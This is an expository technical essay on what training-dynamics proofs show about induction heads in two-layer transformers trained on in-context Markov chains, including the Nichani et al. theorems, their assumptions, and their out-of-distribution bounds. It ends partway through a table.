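# What Training-Dynamics Proofs of Induction Heads Guarantee Out of Distribution

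## Induction heads, in-context Markov chains and kinds of distribution shift

An induction head is a circuit in a transformer that predicts the next token by finding earlier occurrences of the current token and copying what followed them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tied this circuit to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as its input gets longer, with no change to its weights. The paper found that language models with at least two layers acquire most of this ability in a short window early in training, the same window in which induction heads form. Its evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong in small attention-only models and mostly correlational in large ones.

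Theorists then asked why training produces the circuit. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extended the result to data in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Both proofs assume synthetic training data generated by a precisely specified process. Whether the trained circuit still predicts well on data from a different process is a separate question, and the answer depends on which part of the process changed.

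### Two layers of attention

An attention layer gives each position in a sequence a weighted average of what stands at that position and the earlier ones. To get the weights, the layer computes a score for each candidate position and passes the scores through the softmax function,

softmax(v)ᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ),

which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiply the scores by ten and the first position takes practically all the weight. A single number in front of the scores, the attention strength, therefore sets how sharply the layer concentrates on the best match.

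The theoretical models represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that token and 0 everywhere else. Averaging these vectors gives the frequency of each token, so an attention layer's output can serve directly as a probability forecast.

An induction head needs two such layers. Take the sequence A B C A. The useful fact is that B came right after the first A, but nothing in the token B itself records this. The first layer supplies the record by copying to each position the token one step back:

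| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Token copied by layer one | none | A | B | C |

The second layer compares the current token, the A at position 4, with the bottom row. Position 2 matches, so it gets the high weight, and the layer copies the token there, B, as its forecast.

Neither step depends on which tokens A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word statistics don't help. They conclude that the heads can in some sense work out of distribution, provided the early part of the context is representative of the later part. The later theorems state a version of this claim with explicit conditions.

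### A new Markov chain for every sequence

A Markov chain generates a sequence in which each new token depends only on the one before it. Its transition matrix is a table with one row per token, and each row lists the probabilities of the tokens that could come next. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) draw a new matrix for every training sequence, so the model can't rely on one table stored in its weights and has to estimate the matrix from the sequence itself. This is the in-context Markov chain task, and the distribution that supplies the matrices is the training prior. In their main setting there are two or three tokens, and each row is equally likely to be any probability distribution over them.

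Ordinary small transformers do learn this task. Edelman and colleagues found that the models' predictions were uniform at first, then based on how often each token had appeared in the context, and finally, after a rapid transition, based on which tokens had followed the current one.

Nichani and colleagues use a more general version, in which a dependency structure shared by all sequences assigns positions a parent. The parent is an earlier position whose token determines which row of the transition matrix applies. In the plain Markov chain, it is the previous position. Nichani and colleagues also draw the last token of each input uniformly at random, so the model must predict from every row equally often. Chen and colleagues do not require this.

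The natural forecast comes from counting. Let N(s) be the number of times token s has occurred with a successor, and N(s, s′) the number of times that successor was s′. The count-based estimate of the transition probability is

π̂(s′ | s) = N(s, s′) / N(s).

In the ten-token sequence A B C A B A C A B A, the current token A occurred earlier at positions 1, 4, 6 and 8, followed by B, B, C and B. These counts give B an estimated probability of 3/4, C 1/4 and A zero. An induction head with a very large attention strength produces the same probabilities. Layer one places a copy of A at positions 2, 5, 7 and 9, and layer two averages the tokens at those positions. At finite strength, the other positions also keep a little weight, which *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) interprets as a smoothed estimate over partial matches.

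A probability of zero for A is too confident after four observations. Under the uniform prior of Edelman and colleagues, the best forecast adds one to every count, (N(s, s′) + 1) / (N(s) + k) for k distinct tokens, which here gives 1/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C. This correction shrinks as the sequence grows, so forecasts from raw counts are noticeably off at first but become close to optimal.

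The conditional k-gram model, as *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) defines it, extends this counting by matching the last k tokens instead of only the last one. With k = 2, the current context in the example is B A. That pair occurred only once before, at positions 5 and 6, and C followed it, so the estimate puts all its probability on C. Longer matches give more specific information but leave fewer observations to average.

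### How the proofs simplify training

A full transformer has too many interacting weights for a complete analysis, so the theorists work with a reduced model, in which most weight blocks have preset values and only a few change during training. Nichani and colleagues first trained complete two-layer networks and saw that all but three blocks of weights stayed small. They then fixed that pattern and kept two trainable tables. For a sequence of T tokens from an alphabet of size S, the forecast is

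f(s₁, …, s_T) = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A₁) X A₂ᵀ x_T ).

Here X stacks the one-hot tokens, x_T is the last token, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The T × T matrix A₁ holds the first layer's position scores, so the rows of softmax(A₁) X are the copied tokens. The S × S matrix A₂ scores each copied token against x_T. The model is an induction head when A₁ is large wherever the column is one step before the row and A₂ is β times the identity matrix, where the attention strength β is large. Position i then has score β if the token before it equals x_T and 0 otherwise.

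Training lowers the population loss, which is the expected prediction error over the entire training distribution, as if there were infinitely many training sequences. Chen and colleagues write this loss as the average of −log(f + ε), where f is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when that token never appeared in the context. They also replace discrete training steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights Θ follow dΘ/dt = −∇L(Θ). Both teams train one layer at a time and keep the other weights frozen. Nichani and colleagues train A₁ first, with A₂ at a tiny multiple of the identity, and then train A₂.

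### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Suppose a model was trained on sequences of length 100 over a three-token vocabulary, where each position's parent is the previous position and the prior keeps every entry of the transition matrix between 0.2 and 0.6. Test data can differ from this training data in several ways that require different arguments.

The mildest case is a new transition matrix drawn from the training prior. This test is in distribution because the population loss averages over such draws, even though a continuous prior has zero probability of repeating a training matrix exactly. Success shows that the model can infer a transition matrix from the context, but a bound on the population loss already covers this case.

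A matrix with a row such as 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 lies outside the prior, so training sequences never come from it. Whether a matrix is out of distribution depends on the prior as well as the matrix. If the training sequences come from a fixed list of 50 matrices, a 51st is out of distribution even if the same random procedure generated all 51.

The test data can change which earlier token each token depends on while the transition matrices stay ordinary. Suppose each test token depends on the token two steps back. The odd and even positions then form two chains that share a transition matrix but are independent if their starting tokens are. The token just before a position therefore carries no information about the token at that position. An induction head that still treats the previous token as the parent estimates the probability of s′ after s from how often s′ has followed s in the context.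 A direct calculation shows that this frequency tends to the overall frequency of s′, whatever s is. More context does not help, because the circuit matches on the wrong position.

Finally, the test sequence may be longer than 100 tokens. The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues must first be defined for such sequences, because A₁ has one row per training position and so no row for position 101. Chen and colleagues instead attach first-layer weights to distances, such as "three steps back", which are still defined at later positions.

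### What a low training loss leaves open

A low average training loss only weakly limits the loss on rare inputs, and it doesn't limit the loss on inputs with probability zero under the training distribution. Suppose the excess loss, the gap to the best achievable forecast, averages 0.01 nats. Inputs that make up one thousandth of the training distribution could still have an excess loss of 10 nats each, whereas a uniform guess among three tokens never has an excess loss above log 3, or about 1.1 nats.

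The gap matters in practice because a different algorithm can fit the training data as well as counting does, or better. Suppose there are two tokens and the training prior contains only two matrices. Under the first, the chain repeats its current token with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.1. A model could memorize both matrices, infer which one produced the context, and forecast with its probabilities. After A A A A, this method is 99.9% sure of the first matrix and forecasts another A with probability 0.899, close to the first matrix's 0.9. Plain counting gives 1, and counting with the add-one correction gives 0.8. Retrieving the memorized matrices therefore predicts the training data better than counting does.

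If a chain repeats its token with probability 0.6, 20 transitions contain 12 repeats and 8 switches on average. With those counts, the odds in favour of the 0.9 matrix are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Retrieval therefore forecasts a repeat with probability 0.9, and its excess loss is 0.31, compared with 0.02 for a coin flip. As the context grows, retrieval puts more weight on the wrong matrix, while the estimate from counts converges to 0.6.

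Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found this contest in real training runs. They trained two-layer transformers on fixed lists of between 4 and 2,048 transition matrices over ten tokens, then tested them on both the training matrices and newly generated ones. Models trained on short lists did well on the training matrices and badly on new ones. After 839 training steps, the error on new matrices fell abruptly once the list reached 64 matrices, and for longer lists the two errors were nearly equal. With 128 matrices, an induction head emerged after about 600 steps and both errors dropped, but later in training the error on new matrices rose again while the error on training matrices did not. Park and colleagues suggest that retrieval slowly displaces counting because it eventually achieves a lower training loss. A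 network four times as wide needed 16 times as many matrices before counting appeared.

These experiments cover one family of small networks, so they do not show how often retrieval prevails elsewhere. They are enough as counterexamples, because out-of-distribution error rose while training continued to reduce the loss. The problem also extends well beyond Markov chains. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the gap as a matter of definition, because the training objective uses only data from the training domain.

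### From the weights to a guarantee

A proof about unfamiliar inputs therefore has to go through the weights, and it does so in two steps.

1. An optimization theorem locates the weights. Given the model, the training data, the starting point and the training schedule, it shows that training ends inside some small set W.
2. A second argument takes any weights in W and works out what the function does on every input in some class C. It shows, for instance, that the forecast stays within a stated distance of the true probabilities.

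Only step 1 depends on the training distribution. Step 2 concerns a known function, so C can contain inputs that training never produces. Nichani and colleagues use this approach. Their first theorem shows that, after training, the first layer places nearly all its weight on each token's parent. Their second covers every test matrix whose entries all exceed a fixed floor, however unlikely that matrix is under the prior. The floor ensures that a long sequence visits every token often enough for the counts to give accurate estimates of the transition probabilities.

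The reduced model can do little retrieval because its forecast is always a weighted average of tokens in the context, so it cannot simply output a stored row of probabilities. The networks of Park and colleagues also contain feed-forward layers, and during the retrieval phases the researchers could reconstruct the training matrices from neurons in those layers. Step 1 for the reduced model is therefore partly a result of its architecture, and it does not automatically carry over to a network with more places to store information.

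Other results about induction heads establish only part of this chain. Edelman and colleagues construct explicit weights that make a two-layer transformer compute the count-based estimate, which proves that good weights exist but not that training reaches them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that the weights of a modified transformer stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, and they observe that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. This result narrows the path that training can take, but a claim about unfamiliar inputs would still need an argument like step 2.

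The guarantee also covers all inputs in C and no others. If C consists of sequences with the old dependency structure and new matrices, the proof doesn't cover sequences whose parents have moved, and the two-steps-back example shows that the same weights can fail completely on them. The argument can also give a negative result, if the weights identified in step 1 turn out in step 2 to be useless on the new inputs.

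## How gradient descent finds which token depends on which

A proof of where training leaves the weights has to follow the gradient through two layers that depend on each other. The second layer has nothing useful to match until the first layer copies the right earlier token. But while the second layer doesn't use the copied tokens, changing them does not change the loss, so the first layer gets no gradient. Before a full proof existed, theorists analysed the first few gradient steps.

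In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues train on sequences where most tokens follow one fixed table of transition probabilities. A few trigger tokens each have a successor that is fixed within a sequence but changes between sequences. The two-layer transformer has frozen random embeddings, which are almost orthogonal in high dimension. For a single weight matrix between such embeddings, they prove that a gradient step on the population loss strengthens each input-output pair in proportion to how far its true probability exceeds the predicted one, so the matrix becomes a lookup table. They then apply this idea from the top down, with the output weights learning while attention is still nearly uniform and the attention weights sharpening afterwards. A few such steps recover the tables, though Nichani and colleagues call the argument heuristic and note that it needs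 far more distinct tokens than positions. In an experiment relevant to unfamiliar inputs, the induction head was active only for the trigger tokens when all training sequences shared them, but for every repeated token when the triggers varied.

Edelman and colleagues studied the in-context Markov chain task with two tokens, after removing the softmax functions from the network. This leaves a 2 × 2 matrix that scores pairs of tokens, and one weight for each distance the first layer can look back. All the matrix entries and weights start at the same constant. After one gradient step, the diagonal of the matrix has grown about four times as much as the other entries, so the second layer begins to score matching tokens higher. The distance weights are not yet useful, because the largest increase goes to distance zero, the current token. The weight for one token back becomes the largest only after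 a second step. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps can reach the full counting solution, but in that proof the second step uses a different data distribution, made up of especially informative transition matrices.

At about the same time, Nichani and colleagues analyzed training from the starting weights and proved a bound on the final loss. Their result holds for any number of tokens and for dependency structures other than the plain chain.

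### The task and the full network

In their task, each sequence has its own transition matrix π, and every position has at most one parent, which excludes n-gram data. Positions without a parent, called roots, have tokens drawn from μ, the long-run token frequencies under π, except the last token in the sequence, which is uniformly random. Besides the plain chain, the task allows other structures. In one, every odd position is a root and every even position is the child of its left neighbour, as in a list of question-answer pairs.

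The full networks that Nichani and colleagues trained before simplifying had one attention head per layer. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a shared vector at every position, which mixes different pieces of information together. They used a disentangled transformer, which appends each output instead. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and 20 positions, the vector at each position starts with 30 entries, a one-hot code for the token and another for the position. The first layer appends 30 more and the second appends 60, for a total of 120. They prove that disentangled and ordinary attention-only transformers can compute the same functions if the ordinary one is wide enough, but the two may still learn differently under gradient descent.

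The rows of the training matrices came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of random probability vectors, with parameter 0.1. Rows drawn this way usually put most of their probability on one or two tokens. After 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps, the three blocks of weights that had not stayed small looked like this:

- In the first layer, the block that compares positions with positions had become a picture of the dependency structure, large where the column is the row's parent.
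- In the second layer, the block that compares the current token with the copied tokens was close to a multiple of the identity matrix.
- In the output matrix, the block that reads off the second layer's average of tokens was also close to a multiple of the identity.

The same pattern appeared for chains, question-answer pairs and a random structure. On 20 random structures with 20 positions and three tokens, the first layer put most of its attention on the true parent, with an average weight of 0.837 across positions and structures and a standard deviation of 0.054 between structures. An ordinary transformer with feed-forward layers also ended with an average attention pattern close to the dependency structure. For the random structure, however, the roots in this transformer attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

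### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

The reduced model trains only the first two of these blocks, A₁ and A₂, and fixes the output block to the identity. Training starts from A₁ = 0 and A₂ = β₀I for a tiny β₀, then takes τ₁ gradient steps on A₁ followed by τ₂ steps on A₂. If A₂ started at 0, the prediction would not depend on A₁, so the first stage could not train A₁. Starting at β₀I also gives the second layer a slight bias toward matching tokens, which the network of Edelman and colleagues had to learn in its first step.

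The theorem requires a constant γ > 0 for which the training prior satisfies four conditions:

- **Floor.** Every entry of every matrix exceeds γ/S.
- **Dependence.** The rows of every matrix differ from its long-run frequencies, with Σₛ ‖π(· | s) − μ‖² ≥ γ²/S. If all rows equalled μ, the tokens would be independent and there would be no parent to find.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the tokens leaves the prior unchanged.
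- **Constant mean.** Averaged over the prior, every entry of the matrix equals 1/S.

In addition, at least a fraction γ of the positions must have a parent.

Nichani and colleagues remark that a matrix with Dirichlet rows meets the conditions with probability 0.99 for some constant γ. How small γ must be depends heavily on the Dirichlet parameter. Their experiments use a parameter of 0.1 with ten tokens. By direct calculation, the smallest of the matrix's 100 entries is then below 10⁻²⁰ more than half the time, and a γ that small makes the theorem's bound useless. The experiments therefore support the mechanism in a setting where the proof gives no useful guarantee.

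The length of the sequence, T, matters through the effective sequence length, T_eff. The dependency structure forms a set of separate trees, whose leaves are the positions that are nobody's parent. T_eff is T divided by the number of leaves in the tree with the most leaves. The plain chain has one leaf, so T_eff = T, and the question-answer pairs also give T. If position 1 is instead the parent of every position from 2 to T − 1, T_eff is barely above 1, however long the sequence, because every transition starts from the same token and reveals only one row of π.

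Let L* be the lowest achievable loss, which is the average entropy of the rows of π. Theorem 1 states that if T_eff is larger than some polynomial in 1/γ and S, then there are learning rates, step counts and a constant ε in the loss for which training ends with

L − L* ≲ log T / T_eff^(cγ)

softmax(A₁)ᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎ ≥ 1 − O(1/T) for every position i with a parent p(i).

Here c is a universal constant, and ≲ hides a factor polynomial in 1/γ and S. The companion theorem on transition matrices outside the training prior starts from the weights this theorem describes.

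### Why the first layer settles on the parent

Let s be the current token, and let zᵢ be the total weight that row i of the first layer puts on earlier copies of s. The second layer gives position i the score β₀zᵢ. For tiny β₀, the softmax is almost linear, and the forecast for token s′ becomes

f(s′) ≈ μ̂(s′) + (β₀/T) Σᵢ (1[sᵢ = s′] − μ̂(s′)) zᵢ,

where μ̂(s′) is the share of s′ in the sequence and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At this stage the model forecasts overall token frequencies, with a slight correction. The correction is positive if positions that hold s′ have a larger z than other positions.

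Now shift a little first-layer weight in row i onto position j. This raises zᵢ whenever sⱼ = s. Work out the effect on the loss, average over the possible current tokens, and replace μ̂ by μ, which is accurate for long sequences. The loss falls in proportion to the score

g(i, j) = E[ π(sᵢ | sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ) ] − 1.

The ratio is the probability that the token at i follows the token at j, divided by the overall probability of the token at i. If the two positions are independent, the ratio averages 1 and the score is zero. A gradient step changes entry j of row i in proportion to pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where pⱼ is the current first-layer weight on j, gⱼ is the score for j, and ḡ is the average score under those weights. The entry with the highest score therefore grows, and entries with below-average scores shrink.

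For the parent, the pair (s, s′) occurs with probability μ(s)π(s′ | s), and the score becomes

g(i, p(i)) = E[ Σ μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1,

with the sum over all pairs of tokens. This is the chi-squared mutual information between a token and its parent. In general, the chi-squared mutual information of two variables Y and Z is Σ P(y, z)² / (P(y)P(z)) − 1. It is zero exactly when they are independent.

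It remains to show that every other earlier position scores lower. Because ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2, the score of position j is at most the average of the mutual information between sᵢ and its parent and the mutual information between sᵢ and sⱼ. Position j can influence or reflect the token at i only through the parent. The data processing inequality states that information cannot increase when it passes through an intermediate variable, so the second quantity can't exceed the first.

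The floor on the entries of π makes the inequality strict. Any two rows of π overlap by at least γ, so each extra link multiplies the information by at most 1 − γ. The dependence condition keeps the parent's information above γ²/S. Together, these two bounds put the parent ahead of every other earlier position by at least γ³/(2S). Position i itself needs a separate argument, which uses the constant-mean condition.

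Once the parent's entry is the largest in its row, each gradient step widens the gap until the softmax puts all but O(1/T) of the weight on the parent. This takes on the order of T² log T / (η₁β₀) steps, where η₁ is the learning rate. For a root, every score is zero, so the row stays close to uniform.

A direct calculation with three tokens shows the sizes involved. Take the matrix

| From \ To | A | B | C |
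|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three tokens are equally frequent in the long run, so μ cancels from the formulas. The parent's score is the sum of the squared entries minus 1, which is 3 × (1/9 + 1/4 + 1/36) − 1 = 1/6. The grandparent's score uses two-step probabilities, which are 10/36, 13/36 and 13/36 starting from A. Multiplying these by the matching one-step probabilities and adding gives 1/3. The other two rows also give 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. The position's own score is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0.

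Here is the first gradient step for position 4 of a long plain chain, where all four entries start with weight 1/4:

| Position j | 1 | 2 (grandparent) | 3 (parent) | 4 (itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score g(4, j) | −1/72 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Change in A₁, in units of η₁β₀/(ST) | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.032 | −0.010 |

Only the parent's entry rises. The grandparent carries some information about the token, with a chi-squared mutual information of 1/72, but its entry doesn't rise because the score depends on whether tokens that are likely one step after A are also more likely two steps after A, and on balance they aren't.

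A prior that draws this matrix or its transpose with equal probability meets all four conditions for any γ below 1/2. The proof then guarantees that the parent leads by about 1/48, which is an eighth of its true lead.

### Why the attention strength keeps growing

Once A₁ points to the parents, A₂ begins to train. Because the symmetry condition treats all tokens alike, all diagonal entries of A₂ receive one gradient and all off-diagonal entries receive another. A₂ therefore remains β times the identity, up to a constant that the softmax ignores, and training changes only the attention strength β.

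For a long plain chain with a perfect first layer, the forecast after token s has a simple form:

f(s′) = w π(s′ | s) + (1 − w) μ(s′), with w = (e^β − 1) μ(s) / ((e^β − 1) μ(s) + 1).

Positions that follow s get relative weight e^β and all others get 1, so the forecast mixes the correct row, with weight w, and the overall frequencies μ, with weight 1 − w. Raising β moves w towards 1, and the expected loss keeps falling as long as the row differs from μ. In the three-token example, β = 0 gives each token a probability of 1/3. After A, the forecast for B is 0.458 when e^β = 10 and 0.495 when e^β = 100. The true value is 0.5.

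So with infinitely long sequences, β would grow forever. The proof has to deal with finite sequences, in which the counts deviate from their expected values. Nichani and colleagues show that the upward push on β is at least of order e^(−2β), with a constant that depends on γ and S, while the error from finite counts is at most of order e^β √(log T) / T_eff^(1/4). The push is guaranteed to exceed the error as long as e^(3β) is smaller than about T_eff^(1/4). The proof can therefore follow β up to roughly (1/12) log T_eff, minus a much smaller log log T term, which is why β is shown to reach order log T. They choose τ₂ so that training stops there, but nothing in the argument suggests that β would stop growing there by itself.

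These rates are very slow. With the hidden constant set to 1, the guaranteed e^β at a million positions is about 2, and in the three-token example the forecast would still put three quarters of its weight on the overall frequencies. The last line of the proof bounds the excess loss by (log² T / T_eff)^(γ/24), up to constants. For γ = 1/2 and a plain chain, that bound is 0.84 at a million positions and reaches 0.1 only at about 10⁵² positions. In the example, forecasting the overall frequencies without any induction head has an excess loss of 0.087 nats. Theorem 1 therefore establishes where training leads as sequences get longer, but it gives no useful error estimate at any realistic length. The 20-position experiments suggest that the circuit appears at far shorter lengths than the proof can guarantee.

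### What the constant-mean condition rules out

The data processing inequality can't exclude the possibility that position i attends to itself, because a token carries complete information about itself. Its score is

g(i, i) = E[ Σₛ π(s | s) ] − 1,

the expected sum of the probabilities of repeating a token, minus 1. Under the constant-mean condition, each of the S repeat probabilities averages 1/S, so the sum is 1 and the score is exactly zero. The parent's score is positive, so the parent wins.

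Without the condition, it can lose. For a two-token plain chain, all the scores depend on one number, λ, which is the sum of the two repeat probabilities minus 1. A direct calculation shows that the position k steps back has the score E[λᵏ⁺¹], where k = 0 is the position itself:

| Training prior | Itself | Parent | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chain repeats its token with probability 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.410 |
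| Probability 0.9 in half the sequences, 0.1 in the other half | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.410 |
| Both repeat probabilities uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/15 |

The bottom row is the two-token prior of Edelman and colleagues. Its scores alternate between zero and positive, which matches a pattern they found in both their simplified model and trained transformers. Before reaching the correct solution, the first layer develops a bias towards looking back an odd number of steps, even though only looking back one step is useful.

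In the top row, the prior consists of a single "sticky" matrix, which satisfies the floor, dependence and symmetry conditions and fails only the constant-mean condition. The first gradient step raises the entry for the position itself more than the parent's entry. The argument that normally shows the parent's entry keeps its lead now applies to the position's own entry, so after A₁ is trained, the first layer copies each token onto itself.

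Training A₂ does not fix the problem, because the model can reach the best possible training loss without fixing it. The second layer now attends to earlier copies of the current token, and the two tokens are equally common in a long sequence, so the model forecasts a repeat with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). At e^β = 9 that is exactly 0.9, the best possible forecast on the training distribution. But the model favours the current token by a fixed amount, regardless of what followed it earlier. On a chain that repeats with probability 0.1, it still forecasts 0.9, and its excess loss is 1.76 nats, compared with 0.37 for always forecasting 0.5.

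The condition thus excludes priors under which "the next token resembles this one" is a good rule on average. It is stronger than necessary for the first layer. Suppose the sticky matrix generates a share q of the training sequences and the matrix with repeat probability 0.1 generates the rest. The position's own score is then 0.8(2q − 1) and the parent's is still 0.64, so the parent's score is lower only if q is above 0.9.

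## The theorem for transition matrices outside the training distribution

After training, the reduced model estimates transition probabilities from its input sequence, without using the matrices that generated the training sequences. Nichani and colleagues formalize this in their Theorem 2, which bounds the prediction error when a model with the weights that training reaches under Theorem 1 is given a sequence from a matrix that the training prior may never produce.

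### What the theorem states

Let γ be the constant for which the training prior meets its four conditions. Let π_new be any transition matrix over the same S tokens with

π_new(s′ | s) ≥ γ/S for every pair of tokens s and s′.

Draw one sequence from π_new by the same procedure as in training. With probability at least 0.99 over that draw,

max over s′ of |f(s′) − π_new(s′ | s_T)| ≲ log T / T_eff^(cγ).

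Here s_T is the last token, f(s′) is the model's probability that the next token is s′, and c does not depend on γ or S. As in Theorem 1, ≲ hides a factor that depends on γ and S.

The probability of 0.99 is over the sequences drawn from a matrix. For every matrix above the floor, the error bound holds for at least 99% of these sequences, even if someone studies the trained weights and picks the worst possible matrix.

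The new matrix must satisfy only one of the four conditions on the training prior, the floor on transition probabilities. Its rows may all be equal, so that the right forecast is the overall token frequencies. If γ is at most 0.2, it may also be the two-token chain that repeats its token with probability 0.9. A training prior containing only that chain would lead the first layer to copy each token onto itself, but the chain causes no problem as a test case once training has found the parents.

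The rest of the setup is the same as in training. The test sequence has the same length T and the same dependency structure, its roots follow the long-run frequencies of π_new, and its last token is uniformly random. Drawing the last token uniformly makes the test harder than natural sampling would, because a token that makes up 1% of the sequence is still the last token in 1/S of the cases. The model therefore can't do well by handling only the common tokens.

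The paper's experiments measure learned weights and attention patterns but don't test predictions for transition matrices outside the prior, so the paper's evidence for Theorem 2 is its proof.

### How the proof gets from weights to forecasts

The proof starts from the weights that training reaches under Theorem 1: the first layer attends almost entirely to parents, roots spread their attention almost evenly, and e^β is of order T_eff^(1/12), up to a logarithmic factor. The rest of the proof does not use the training prior. It assumes only the lower bound on π_new and that at least a fraction γ of the positions have a parent.

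Replacing the trained first layer with one that copies parents exactly changes the forecast by at most the order of β/T. On a plain chain, leaving aside the two positions without a parent, the forecast after the last token s is then a ratio of counts:

f(s′) = [(e^β − 1) N(s, s′) + n(s′)] / [(e^β − 1) N(s) + T].

N(s) and N(s, s′) are the transition counts defined earlier, and n(s′) is the number of times s′ appears anywhere in the sequence. If β is large, the first terms dominate and the forecast is close to the count-based estimate N(s, s′)/N(s).

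Dividing the numerator and denominator by T leaves only frequencies. The floor keeps these close to their long-run values in two ways. It makes every token's long-run frequency at least γ/S, and it limits the correlation between two tokens separated by d links of the dependency structure to at most order (1 − γ/S)^d. The share of positions that hold s′ and whose parent holds s is therefore close to its expected value, with a mean squared error of order 1/T_eff.

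Roots are noisier because the first layer gives a root the average of all the tokens up to that point, and early in the sequence there are only a few. Including roots raises the bound on the mean squared error of the whole forecast to order (1 + β²) log T / √T_eff.

Some bias would remain even if every frequency were exact, because a finite β leaves some weight on positions that don't match. Roots again add the most bias, and in a list of question-answer pairs, half the positions are roots. At a typical root, a share μ(s) of the averaged tokens equals s, so the second layer gives the root a score of βμ(s), compared with β for a true match. The weight of a root relative to a match is therefore e^(−β(1 − μ(s))), which is close to 1 if s is very common. The floor limits how common s can be, because the other tokens must have a total frequency of at least γ(S − 1)/S ≥ γ/2, so the bias is at most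 of order e^(−βγ/2).

The γ in the exponent comes from this. On a plain chain, a direct calculation bounds the bias by e^(−β)/μ(s), so the exponent need not shrink with γ. The rate is still slow, because the proof guarantees only a small e^β.

The two errors together give

E[(f(s′) − π_new(s′ | s))²] ≲ (1 + β²) log T / √T_eff + e^(−βγ).

The last step turns this average over sequences into a bound that holds for most individual sequences. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Nichani and colleagues apply this with k = 100S² to the squared error for each of the S² pairs (s, s′), so the chance that any pair exceeds its limit is at most S² × 1/(100S²) = 0.01. On at least 99% of sequences, every error is therefore at most 10S times its root-mean-square value. This is slightly stronger than the theorem, because the forecast is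 accurate for all possible last tokens at once.

The final line of the published proof omits a required square root. Restoring it changes the exponent cγ from γ/12 to γ/24, but the theorem's statement stays the same because it leaves c unspecified.

### What the rate means at realistic lengths

Suppose cγ were 0.1. This is larger than any value the proof gives, because γ is below 1 and so γ/24 is below 0.042. For a plain chain of 10,000 tokens, the bound would then be log(10,000)/10,000^0.1 ≈ 9.2/2.5 ≈ 3.7. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 3.7 rules nothing out. The bound grows with T until about T = 22,000 and first falls below 1 near T = 3 × 10¹⁵.

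The sharper expression from the proof of Theorem 1 does not give a useful bound either. For γ = 1/2 and three tokens, the factor of 10S from Markov's inequality raises its value at a million positions from 0.84 to about 25, before counting the other hidden constants. The performance of a circuit of practical size on a new matrix depends on the β that training reaches.

### Why rare tokens need a floor

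Suppose that a share m of the positions has the current token as parent. Since each of these positions gets e^β times the weight of any other, the share of the weight on positions that do not match is

(1 − m) / (1 − m + m e^β).

This is the factor 1 − w from the plain-chain formula of the previous section, multiplied by 1 − m, because the overall frequencies in that formula also include the matching positions. With β = 5, e^β is about 148, and the formula gives:

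| Share of matching positions, m | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on non-matching positions | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

When the current token makes up a quarter of the sequence, the circuit is nearly an ideal counter, but when it makes up only 1%, two fifths of the forecast comes from positions unrelated to it. If A follows this rare token with probability 0.9 and makes up half of the rest of the sequence, the model forecasts A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

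A longer sequence doesn't fix this, because with β fixed it reduces the noise in the counts but leaves the share of non-matching weight unchanged. Half of the weight goes to matches only when e^β = (1 − m)/m, which gives β = 4.6 for m = 0.01. Reducing the non-matching share to 0.02 for such a token would require a β of about 8.5.

A bound that holds for every test matrix therefore requires every token to be common enough for the available β. The floor ensures this by making every long-run frequency at least γ/S, which compensates for a weakness of soft attention.

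### Two training matrices can be enough

π_new can lie far outside the training distribution, and the three-token example from the previous section is an extreme case. In the example matrix, the chain moves forward through the cycle A, B, C with probability 1/2, backward with probability 1/6, and stays put with probability 1/3. Its transpose swaps the forward and backward probabilities. A prior that picks one of these two matrices with equal probability meets all four conditions for any γ below 1/2, so Theorem 2 covers every three-token matrix whose entries are all at least 1/6.

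Training on two transition matrices guarantees accuracy on a continuous family of such matrices, for long enough sequences. In every training sequence, the next token matches the current one with probability 1/3, while the family includes matrices where this probability ranges from 1/6 to 2/3.

The family is not most of the matrices there are. If each row is equally likely to be any probability distribution over three tokens, a matrix has all entries above γ/3 with probability (1 − γ)⁶. The conditions on the prior only get easier to meet as γ shrinks, so the same two training matrices also support the theorem with a smaller γ. A smaller γ covers more test matrices at a slower rate:

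| γ | Smallest allowed entry | Share of three-token matrices covered | Exponent γ/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
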